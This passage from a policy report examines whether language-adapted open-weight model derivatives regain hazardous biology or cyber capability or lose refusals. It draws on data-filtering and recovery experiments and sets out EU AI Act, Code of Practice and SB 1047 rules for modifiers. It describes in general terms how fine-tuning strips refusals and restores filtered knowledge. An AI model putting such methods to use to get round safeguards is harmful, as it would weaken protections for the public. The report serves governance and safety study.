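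If the later training taught the model to refuse, the chat vector should contain some of that refusal behavior. Swallow LLM's *Llama3 Swallow* (2024) reports that the team used both a chat vector and instruction tuning for the Llama 3 models that Suzuki and colleagues tested. The chat vector may partly explain why Swallow 8B did about as well as Meta's model. But the test included no version without the chat vector, and the instruction tuning could have had the same effect.

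Merging takes little compute because it needs no further training. In the Swallow team's comparison, two Japanese models built on Qwen2.5 gained their reasoning skills this way and showed no obvious weaknesses. The main limitation is that the models must belong to the same family, because the subtraction makes sense only between corresponding weights. Merging may also be less effective at transferring refusals, because developers fit a chat vector to the original model's weights, and hundreds of billions of tokens of new training may have changed the adapted model's weights too much.

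### What adapted models still know

Neither the Swallow team's model cards nor its release pages give a score on WMDP or any similar test of hazardous knowledge. The case for thinking that such knowledge survives adaptation is therefore indirect and depends on results from harmless subjects. The card for Llama 3.1 Swallow allows a comparison between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the derivative that started from it, version 0.2. All the scores are out of 100:

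| Test | Original | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic questions in English | 68.1 | 63.5 |
| JMMLU, academic questions in Japanese | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge in English | 69.9 | 62.5 |
| NIILC, general knowledge in Japanese | 41.1 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics in English | 74.3 | 62.0 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in Japanese | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| HumanEval, programming tasks in English | 62.9 | 47.4 |
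| JHumanEval, programming tasks in Japanese | 49.8 | 40.8 |

As in Takase and Honda's tests, the derivative kept most of its academic knowledge and could use more of it in Japanese, but here it also lost some of the original's ability in English. The pretrained models follow the same pattern. tokyotech-llm's *Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B v0.1*, another of the team's model cards, shows MMLU falling from 65.3 to 62.4 and JMMLU rising from 47.7 to 51.8. Random guessing would score about 25 on MMLU, so the adapted model kept roughly 93% of the original's advantage over guessing.

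If knowledge of dangerous pathogens changes like other academic knowledge, a Japanese speaker could get more of it from the derivative than from the original, while an English speaker would get slightly less. That assumption is reasonable, but an average across dozens of subjects can hide a large change in one. The steeper fall on TriviaQA might mean that models lose isolated facts sooner than broad understanding, in which case they could also lose rare technical details. MMLU includes questions on virology and computer security, so the team could make its results more informative by publishing a score for each subject.

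The drop in programming skill probably made Llama 3.1 Swallow less useful to an attacker who wanted help with code. Such losses are an unreliable safety margin, because developers who adapt models see them as defects and keep getting better at preventing them. *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5* (2025) reports gains of 15.5 points in Japanese programming, 10.8 in mathematics and 6.5 on JMMLU over version 0.2.

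GPT-OSS Swallow 20B outperformed the gpt-oss model it was built on in several areas, gaining 13 points on questions about Japan, 4.2 on GPQA's science questions in Japanese, and 23.3 on problems from an American mathematics competition. Some of these gains may reflect how the team ran the tests. It compared the models at gpt-oss's medium reasoning setting, and the original would probably have done better at a higher one. The larger derivative lost 8.6 points on GPQA in English. The team has not explained the loss but suspects that its testing method may have contributed.

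The results bear on how far OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss covers this derivative, although science questions and competition mathematics don't test weapons knowledge. At the price assumed earlier, training the 120B model on 400 billion more tokens would cost at most about $1.3 million, which the attacker in OpenAI's scenario could afford. But OpenAI did not test continued pretraining, so only a direct comparison of the two models in biology and cybersecurity would show whether the derivative is still within the range OpenAI examined.

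The Qwen3 models are easier to compare. The team has published three versions of Qwen3 Swallow 8B, saved after continued pretraining, after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning. Alibaba has published the pretrained model that Swallow was built on and its own finished model. Anyone with suitable hardware could give all five the same harmful requests and WMDP questions, in Japanese and English, and see at which stage the refusals and knowledge changed.

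## Experiments on whether new training data adds hazardous knowledge

A derivative can exceed the original model's risk rating only if adaptation adds hazardous capability. Comparing the derivative with the original seldom shows where a capability came from, because outsiders rarely know what text the original was trained on. Several research groups have therefore run more controlled experiments. They removed a subject from a model's pretraining data, checked that this reduced the model's knowledge of it, and then measured how quickly training on the subject restored that knowledge.

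Developers who adapt a model to another language could accidentally train it on hazardous text that the original developer had filtered out, because they may not know what was removed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several other frontier developers mention similar filtering without giving precise details of what they removed or how much.

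### Removing a subject from a language model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from English web pages. The last 50 billion mixed web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and example instructions. The team trained one model on all of this text and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data for the others.

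The filter's first stage flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which the team had used a language model to extract from papers on dual-use biology (research with both peaceful and harmful applications). In the second stage, a small classifier judged whether each flagged document was relevant. For the strictest filter, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final mixture. In tests, the term list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

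The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, some of which can be answered without that knowledge. A model that always picks the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Three other language models chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. The team therefore also used two harder versions of the test. One leaves out those 405 questions. The other never shows the model the four options together and records which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

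| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| Without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Options judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, general academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |

On the third test, the filtered model did no better than chance, and it lost less than two points of general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore what the filter had removed. They trained the models on 24,453 papers about dual-use biology, including some used to write WMDP's questions, for two passes totaling 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

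O'Brien and colleagues report 305 million tokens as the largest amount of training that their models withstood. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. The first reading is safer because the experiment ended at 305 million tokens, and full recovery may take more.

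A null result from the same experiment matters more for language adaptation. When the team trained the filtered models in the same way on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, their scores on the hazardous questions did not change. The team also gave this training to models that had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, and those models quickly regained the knowledge. Harmless general text could therefore restore knowledge that was still in the weights, but it did not add the hazardous knowledge that the filtered models had never learned.

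However, WikiText is in English, and a language project uses hundreds of times more text. The models were weak by commercial standards, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the public WMDP questions. None had formal instruction tuning, and no test covered practical help with laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues warn that other attacks could probably extract more than theirs did.

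### Genome and protein models

Evo 2 is trained on DNA sequences rather than text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) further trained the 7-billion-parameter version on viral sequences and tested what it had gained, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*.

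The results depended on how closely the new training data resembled the test data. When the team trained the model on some members of a viral group and tested it on a held-out close relative, the model soon predicted the relative's genome about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. With more distant relatives, the model improved partially in one experiment, after much longer training, and did not improve significantly in another.

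The team also asked the model to rank mutations by their effect on a virus and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. The extra training raised the score from 0.03 to 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. That is close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But a simple statistical model fitted to Evo 2's internal activity did about equally well without further training of Evo 2. The filter had apparently left some of the ability in place, and the extra training made it show up in the model's ordinary output. Wei and colleagues call the performance modest and do not consider it readily exploitable.

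This experiment had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same problem with a 2025 study by Black and colleagues, which also improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it on excluded genomes. To avoid this problem, Maiwald and colleagues built matching pairs of protein models, with and without viral proteins in the training data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens, for less than $80 of computing time. Larger models needed more training.

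In one of their tests, harmless data alone produced part of the gain. The team trained its largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations using only non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.14 to 0.21, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any such training. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. The filtered model's improvement still matters for a release assessment, because the derivative predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins better than the original did, without having been trained on any viral proteins.

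These results transfer only partly to language models. Closely related viruses share long stretches of genetic sequence, so training on one is much like training on the other. Texts about two pathogens may share vocabulary and general methods, but a practical detail about one often can't be worked out from the other. Public databases also hold most of the relevant sequences in the form genome and protein models need. A Thai or Hindi web corpus has no comparable supply of material on dangerous biology, and expert text is expensive to collect. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and questions, which are a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous information. The tests also differ, since predicting a viral sequence more accurately is very different from giving a novice useful advice.

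The importance of neighbouring material probably does carry over. Casper and colleagues similarly interpret the research on filtering as showing that removing an entire field of science gives lasting protection but removing a niche topic does not, and they cite the Evo 2 results as an example of the latter. A developer who further trains a language model on a large body of ordinary virology could therefore restore part of what a narrow weapons filter removed, even if the corpus never mentions weapons.

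### What 300 million tokens means in a corpus of 200 billion

The corpus for Llama 3.1 Swallow had about 200 billion tokens. If 305 million tokens of papers on dangerous biology were enough to undo a filter, such papers would need to make up only about 0.15% of a corpus that size. However, the 305 million figure comes from one model and one kind of test.

A later experiment on medical knowledge gave a very different number. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) pretrained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on text with the most medical fifth removed. It then trained them on biomedical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens each needed to predict unseen papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text. It also tested suppression, which interrupts pretraining at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

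| Model | Specialist text | Share of a 200-billion-token corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered | 305 million tokens | 0.15% | Still resisting |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtered | 0.10 million tokens | 0.00005% | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtered and suppressed | 2.09 million tokens | 0.001% | Matched the unfiltered model |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about 3,000. Model size and subject also differ, but the biggest reason is probably the measure. A model can get better at predicting scientific papers by learning their layout. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) identifies this problem in its own tests, where better predictions could partly reflect citation patterns and section headings instead of dual-use knowledge. Learning the layout takes very little text and does not help a model answer questions about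 virology.

Even with the right test, equal token counts would not have equal effects. One reason is that some texts contain more useful information per token than others. In the *Deep Ignorance* attack, every document was a research paper on the subject, whereas web pages that mention the same terms include news stories and health advice. When O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier to remove only the documents it was most confident about, it removed 0.94% of the web documents. If web pages in another language were similar, and the flagged ones were of average length, a 200-billion-token corpus would contain about 1.9 billion tokens of flagged text, six times as much as the attack used. But a model seems to learn rather little hazardous knowledge per token from ordinary pages, since the unfiltered model's main pretraining included about 4.7 billion tokens of such text, plus any in the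 final mixture, and it finished only 8 to 12 points ahead of the filtered model on the harder tests.

New text also adds less when it overlaps with what the original already knows. The filtered models had never learned the subject, whereas most originals have been through trillions of tokens that probably include much of the published English literature. A Japanese summary of a well-known paper would mainly help such a model discuss the paper in Japanese. Suppose that specialist papers make up 0.15% of a corpus and that the original already knows 90% of their contents. The genuinely new material would then amount to

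200 billion × 0.0015 × 0.1 = 30 million tokens,

a tenth of the amount in the attack. The 90% is invented, and for a filtered original such as gpt-oss it could be much lower in exactly the areas that OpenAI filtered.

The effect of dilution is harder to estimate. Each step of the attack used about 33,000 tokens from relevant papers. In a corpus where such papers make up 0.15%, only about 50 of every 33,000 tokens would come from them, and the rest would adjust the weights for other purposes. This probably slows the learning but can't prevent it, since models acquire nearly all their knowledge from mixed text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* trained an 800-million-parameter model on a mixture in which four dual-use fields, including virology, each made up about 0.25% of the text. The goal was to control access to what the model learned from that text, so the researchers presumably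 expected it to learn something.

Developers can also undo the dilution by saving scientific papers for the end of training. Many already save their best material for this stage, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they used a final mixture with 30% academic text. If a developer adapting a model did the same with its scientific papers, they would make up a far larger share of the data at that stage than they do of the whole corpus.

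### Measuring a specialist derivative

None of the teams described so far tested medical, chemical or cybersecurity derivatives that people use in practice. The closest measurements are OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning, which involved reinforcement learning rather than training on a large new corpus.

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found others built specifically for malicious tasks. These findings don't show that the derivatives gained capabilities, because a model advertised as a hacking assistant may simply be the original without its refusals. Testing for added capability would require comparing the derivative with a version of the original that also has its refusals removed.

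Such a comparison can mislead, as two side results in *Deep Ignorance* show. In the first, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 36 million tokens of multiple-choice material, after removing anything related to dangerous biology. Both models gained about two points on the WMDP questions that remained once the team had excluded the guessable ones, presumably because they had become better at multiple-choice tests. In the second, the team added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models more ignorant, but the models' scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

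A medical derivative that scores three points higher than its original on WMDP may therefore contain no new knowledge about dangerous pathogens. One way to check is to train another derivative of the same original on an equal amount of exam-style material from an unrelated field, such as law. If the medical derivative gained much more than the legal one, and also gained on the version that never presents the options together, the increase would be stronger evidence of new knowledge.

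An unchanged WMDP score does not rule out new hazardous capability, because WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge. A model trained on laboratory records could become better at solving practical problems without scoring higher. None of the experiments above measured chemical knowledge separately.

### Three kinds of adaptation data

Ordinary web text in a new language is the least likely of the common kinds of training data to raise a derivative's rating above its original's. The WikiText result suggests this, as does the large overlap between a general corpus and the knowledge already in most originals. The main doubt concerns originals whose pretraining data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues worked with English web text, and Casper and colleagues list the internet's many languages among the unsolved difficulties of filtering. Even if the original developer thoroughly removed hazardous English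 documents, an adapting developer who trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of unfiltered Korean text could bring in some of the same material, though thinly spread.

Specialist scientific corpora are the most plausible source of added capability. They are dense, can include papers that a filter removed, and cover neighbouring fields that seem to help a model recover a missing topic. Larger models may have more to regain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing medical content from training text word by word, instead of by document, became more effective as models grew. In their largest models, it slowed medical learning by a factor of 7,000 in training compute. After such effective filtering, the original model knows far less medicine than it could learn from a medical library.

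The best defence so far would not protect well against a corpus of that kind. With suppression, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed 20 times as much training, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, and a national medical corpus could contain thousands of times more. The protection lasted longer on medical questions. When they stopped training after roughly 16 million tokens, the suppressed model was still doing worse than the one protected only by filtering.

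A gain in knowledge does not automatically change a model's rating. Training on published papers would probably raise a derivative's score on factual questions first, but developers also assess practical skills such as correcting laboratory protocols. After hostile fine-tuning, gpt-oss still trailed experts at that task.

Agent data, which teaches a model to use tools and complete long tasks, can make a derivative more capable without adding any hazardous facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and found that their filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A derivative that is better at finding and reading documents could make up for its missing knowledge in the same way. The team argues that a person with the same search tool could look the material up directly, so the model would add little. This objection is fair for a single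 fact in a public paper, but less convincing for tasks that involve combining dozens of papers, which is the kind of work agent training is meant to improve.

There is more reason for concern in cybersecurity, because writing code and carrying out long tasks are themselves part of an attack. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether data filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive skills. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises, the model barely improved, but its main weakness in simulated networks was handling long tasks, which training data for agents is meant to improve. A developer who trains a Korean office assistant to plan its work and recover from errors would therefore have good reason to test the model's hacking ability, even if the training data contained nothing about security.

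## The EU rule on when a modified model gets a new responsible provider

The European Union decides who is responsible for an adapted model mainly by the amount of training, although what the adaptation adds depends largely on the training data. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out when a person or company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version.

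The provider can be based outside Europe. The Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market if people in the EU can download it, so a developer in Tokyo or Delhi that posts a model on Hugging Face could qualify. The developer must also supply the model as part of a commercial activity, which might exclude a purely academic release.

### Duties for ordinary models and for those with systemic risk

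The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- inform companies that build the model into their own products
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
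- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

These duties don't include testing whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, which the Act requires only for models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate others. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute the most concrete route into the class. The provider of a model in this class must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

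A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. Pointing to refusals or other safeguards is not enough, because the European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk those safeguards are meant to reduce. The classification therefore works like a pre-mitigation assessment.

Providers of open-weight models do not have to prepare the documentation or appoint a representative if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer, should qualify. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably does not, because it requires separate terms for some larger businesses, and the Commission rejects licences that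 require separate terms above a certain scale of use.

### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify a threshold at which a developer who modifies a model becomes a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this possibility to recital 97, which notes that developers may modify general-purpose models into new ones, and to the definition of a provider in Article 3(3).

Under the Commission's general test, a modified model gets a new responsible provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

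The rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. If the original provider trains its model further, or pays someone else to do so, the Commission regards the result as the same model. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft had the same threshold, but the final guidelines made this restriction explicit. If Muse Spark Open has systemic risk and Meta adapts it to Indonesian, Meta must keep assessing and reducing that risk, however little compute the adaptation takes. A company in Jakarta that did the same training independently would ordinarily have no provider duties for the result.

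The Commission made the threshold relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same text. People who adapt large models would therefore reach a fixed limit with less text. The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the model enough that regulators and other companies need new information, and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. For models with systemic risk, it also believes the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

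### A worked example

For many language models, the Commission estimates training compute as

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A company in Bangkok then adapts the model using 200 billion tokens, about as many as the Swallow team used for Llama 3.1.

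- Adaptation: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP
- Original: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The adaptation used 1.3% of the original's compute, or one twenty-fifth of the threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the share is 200 billion tokens divided by 15 trillion. The company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider under this criterion.

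The Commission has a fallback for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original's compute and cannot estimate it. The fallback replaces the original's compute with the threshold for its class, 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The same adaptation can then get a different answer:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification | Adaptation of 8.4 × 10²² FLOP |
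|---|---|---|
| Compute known to be 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 times below |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 2.5 times above |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 40 times below |

The answer reverses in the second row because the fallback limit is calculated as if the original model had used only 10²³ FLOP, when it used 63 times as much. The fallback also brings back the unequal treatment that the Commission wanted to avoid. Under the limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer adapting a 70-billion-parameter model becomes a provider after training on about 79 billion tokens, while one adapting an 8-billion-parameter model can train on about 694 billion first.

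Developers should rarely need the fallback, since they can usually make an estimate. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, so the Bangkok company only has to establish that the original model was trained on at least 600 billion tokens, three times its own corpus. That is a safe assumption for most recent models of this size. The Commission's examples include language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters that were trained on between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%.

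Hardware records can also provide an estimate of training compute. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on H100 chips for gpt-oss-120b. If the chips averaged half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its own examples, the training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Swallow team continued pretraining on about 400 billion tokens. If every token used all of the model's roughly 120 billion parameters, which overstates the compute, this would have taken 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% of the original. That is well below a third of the original compute but almost nine times the fallback threshold for an ordinary model.

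A different problem arises when the original model is just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning compute probably counts towards that threshold. If the original took 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the Bangkok company's training would take the total just over the limit. But the company would have used less than 1% of the original's compute, so it would not be a provider under the one-third criterion, and it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

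### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk has duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification and the new training data, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only that data. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to provide the documentation.

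If the fallback made the Bangkok company a provider, the company would therefore have to publish a summary of its corpus but would not have to test the derivative's knowledge of virology. An outside assessor might still learn from the summary that the corpus included a large collection of biomedical papers, but it probably would not reveal a few hundred million tokens of hazardous text among 200 billion.

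If the original model has systemic risk, however, the European Commission presumes that the derivative does too, and the new provider takes on the full duties, including evaluation and risk reduction. The Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only the lighter duty to document the modification, so a developer who relied on it could miss the heavier ones.

Few language projects are likely to reach this threshold. If the original model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same assumptions about H100 chips, and at $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5.6 million. A national programme could afford this, but even the generous estimate of the compute the Swallow team used on gpt-oss-120b is less than a tenth of the threshold.

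### Enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff. A developer that became the provider of a new Llama derivative in 2026 probably could not use Meta's extra time, because the derivative would count as a separate model with its own release date.

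The one-third rule is the Commission's interpretation of the Act, not binding law. The Commission bases its enforcement on this interpretation, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines without new legislation, and has said that its approach to modifiers may change as technology and the market develop.

### What the original provider must foresee

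Most language adaptations stay below the one-third threshold, so the original provider's assessment matters more than the rule for new providers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes what that assessment should include for models with systemic risk. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the safety chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the duties for models with systemic risk.

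Signatories to the code promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, given how they plan to release the model. This is a demanding standard for open weights, and the code, like Meta's framework, does not specify how much training the safeguards must withstand. Refusals that survive deliberate attempts to remove them should be more likely to survive a Hindi adaptation, which is not an attack. The code's examples of safeguards also include filtering the training data, giving other developers tools to reduce risk, and withholding the weights at first.

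The code also requires signatories to consider a model without its safeguards. The code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no mitigations, as well as widely used versions, but it does not specify whether a popular derivative made by another company counts as one of them. When signatories decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for later gains in capability and for safeguards that people bypass or switch off. This margin should cover some added capability in a derivative, but the code requires only that it be "appropriate".

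Signatories report the results to the AI Office. They compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability. They also list the conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, as in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. In the chapter's recitals, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream modifiers, possibly through information-sharing agreements. That gives an adapting developer grounds to ask for the results, although a recital is weaker than a commitment.

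Signatories must monitor the model after release. Samwald and colleagues suggest watching software repositories and public forums, which is possible even when people run the model on their own computers. Signatories must also give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, usually one trained to be helpful without refusing. They no longer have to protect the weights from theft once they publish them.

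### Models that are as safe as an assessed one

The code has a test for relying on an earlier model's assessment. An older example framework by METR headed this "Safely derived models", possibly following a draft of the code. The final code uses a broader category, "similarly safe or safer models", which need not be derivatives. METR (2025) uses that phrase in a later version of its framework.

The comparison begins with a safe reference model. This is a model that has completed the full assessment, or was on the market before the code came out, and whose risks there is no other reason to consider unacceptable. The signatory must know enough about the reference model, which the code assumes for its own models and for those where it has all the information needed for a full assessment. A second model qualifies for a given risk if:

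- the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about
- the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk
- the signatory knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, the signatory need not give independent evaluators the usual access after release, but the model is not entirely exempt from assessment.

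This test would detect more of the changes that language adaptation can cause than the one-third rule does. Added virology knowledge should affect benchmark scores, and weaker refusals are a difference in safeguards. Better Japanese could also matter if it let many more people use the model. But the test applies to signatories with systemic-risk models, and most developers who adapt models are not in that group. They would also have trouble meeting the information condition, because they have the original model's weights but seldom know its training data or hazard scores.

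### The case for and against a compute threshold

Compute has practical advantages as a legal trigger. A developer can estimate it before training from two numbers it already needs for planning, and a regulator can check the calculation without handling dangerous test questions. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson called the 10²³ FLOP criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward. The one-third rule is harder to apply because it requires a figure from another company, but it spares a university with a modest corpus from legal duties designed for large developers.

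The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and it is a much worse measure of hazardous change. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on the 305 million tokens of biology papers from the *Deep Ignorance* attack would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.002% of the compute used to train the original. Removing refusals can take even less compute, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the accidental loss of refusals.

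The threshold can also apply to harmless modifications. If the original developer trained a model on 6 trillion tokens and another company trained it on 2.5 trillion more tokens of ordinary web text, the second company would become a provider even if the new text added no hazardous knowledge.

The Commission expects more modifiers to cross the threshold as they use more compute. But original developers are increasing their training too. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, a third of the training data is 12 trillion tokens, 30 times what the Swallow team used for gpt-oss. Many languages may not have that much usable text.

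The one-third compute threshold is only an indicator, and the test is whether the modification changes the model significantly. A developer that added dangerous biological capabilities to a systemic-risk model could arguably become its provider with far less compute. In practice, however, the FAQ tells developers that they become providers specifically when they exceed one third, so most would check only whether they had passed that threshold. The Commission would then need some other reason to examine a small modification.

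The Act already uses a different test for high-risk AI systems. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to one becomes its provider, however much compute they used. A similar rule for general-purpose models could cover lost refusals and added knowledge, but developers would have to measure both before they knew whether the rule applied to them. For a small language project, those measurements could cost more than the paperwork the Commission wanted to spare it.

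*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers placing more duties on the original developer instead, such as blocking fine-tuning above a compute limit, preventing changes that weaken safeguards, and cutting off customers who break the rules. A company can do all of this if it offers fine-tuning on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights. The paper also suggests requiring original developers to specify when a modification is likely to exceed their safety buffer, which would work for open weights. OpenAI, for example, could publish how many points a gpt-oss derivative may gain on a public biology test before the original assessment stops applying. This would reveal roughly how close the original model was to the limit, which companies may prefer to keep private. The test would also have to predict the hazard well.

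Özcan and colleagues would act earlier, by basing how openly a developer may release a model on the evidence about its risks. A developer could give vetted researchers access first and publish the weights only after showing that the risks were manageable. This avoids having to find every dangerous derivative later, but it would delay access for language communities that depend on open weights. The evidence would also have to include what the model can do after other people retrain it.

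## Laws in American states, Japan, South Korea and India

California's legislature passed SB 1047 a year before the European Commission published its one-third rule. The bill would have made original developers responsible for many of the models others derived from theirs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. California and New York have since adopted laws that focus on transparency and assign much less responsibility for derivatives to anyone. In South Korea, a developer who adapts a model can become responsible for it after far less training than in the EU. Japan and India rely mainly on voluntary guidance.

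### The dividing line in SB 1047

The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA policy archive, applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Developers of these models also had duties for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data, which included continued pretraining.

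A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise it had no duties, and the original developer remained responsible.

Suppose a California company trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just enough for the bill to apply. A Thai company then adapts the model with 200 billion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of the amount that would move responsibility to it. The adaptation would cost about $800,000 on the assumptions used earlier for H100 chips.

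An earlier draft of the bill, which *SB 1047 Is Weakened* by TheZvi quotes, put the line at 25% of the original model's training compute. The California Assembly later analysed a version with the fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but no minimum cost. For this 400-billion-parameter model, the choice of rule makes little difference:

| Rule | Training needed before responsibility moves |
|---|---|
| Early draft of SB 1047 (25% of the original's compute) | 11.25 trillion tokens |
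| Final SB 1047 (3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 12.5 trillion tokens |
| EU guidelines (one third of the original's compute) | 15 trillion tokens |

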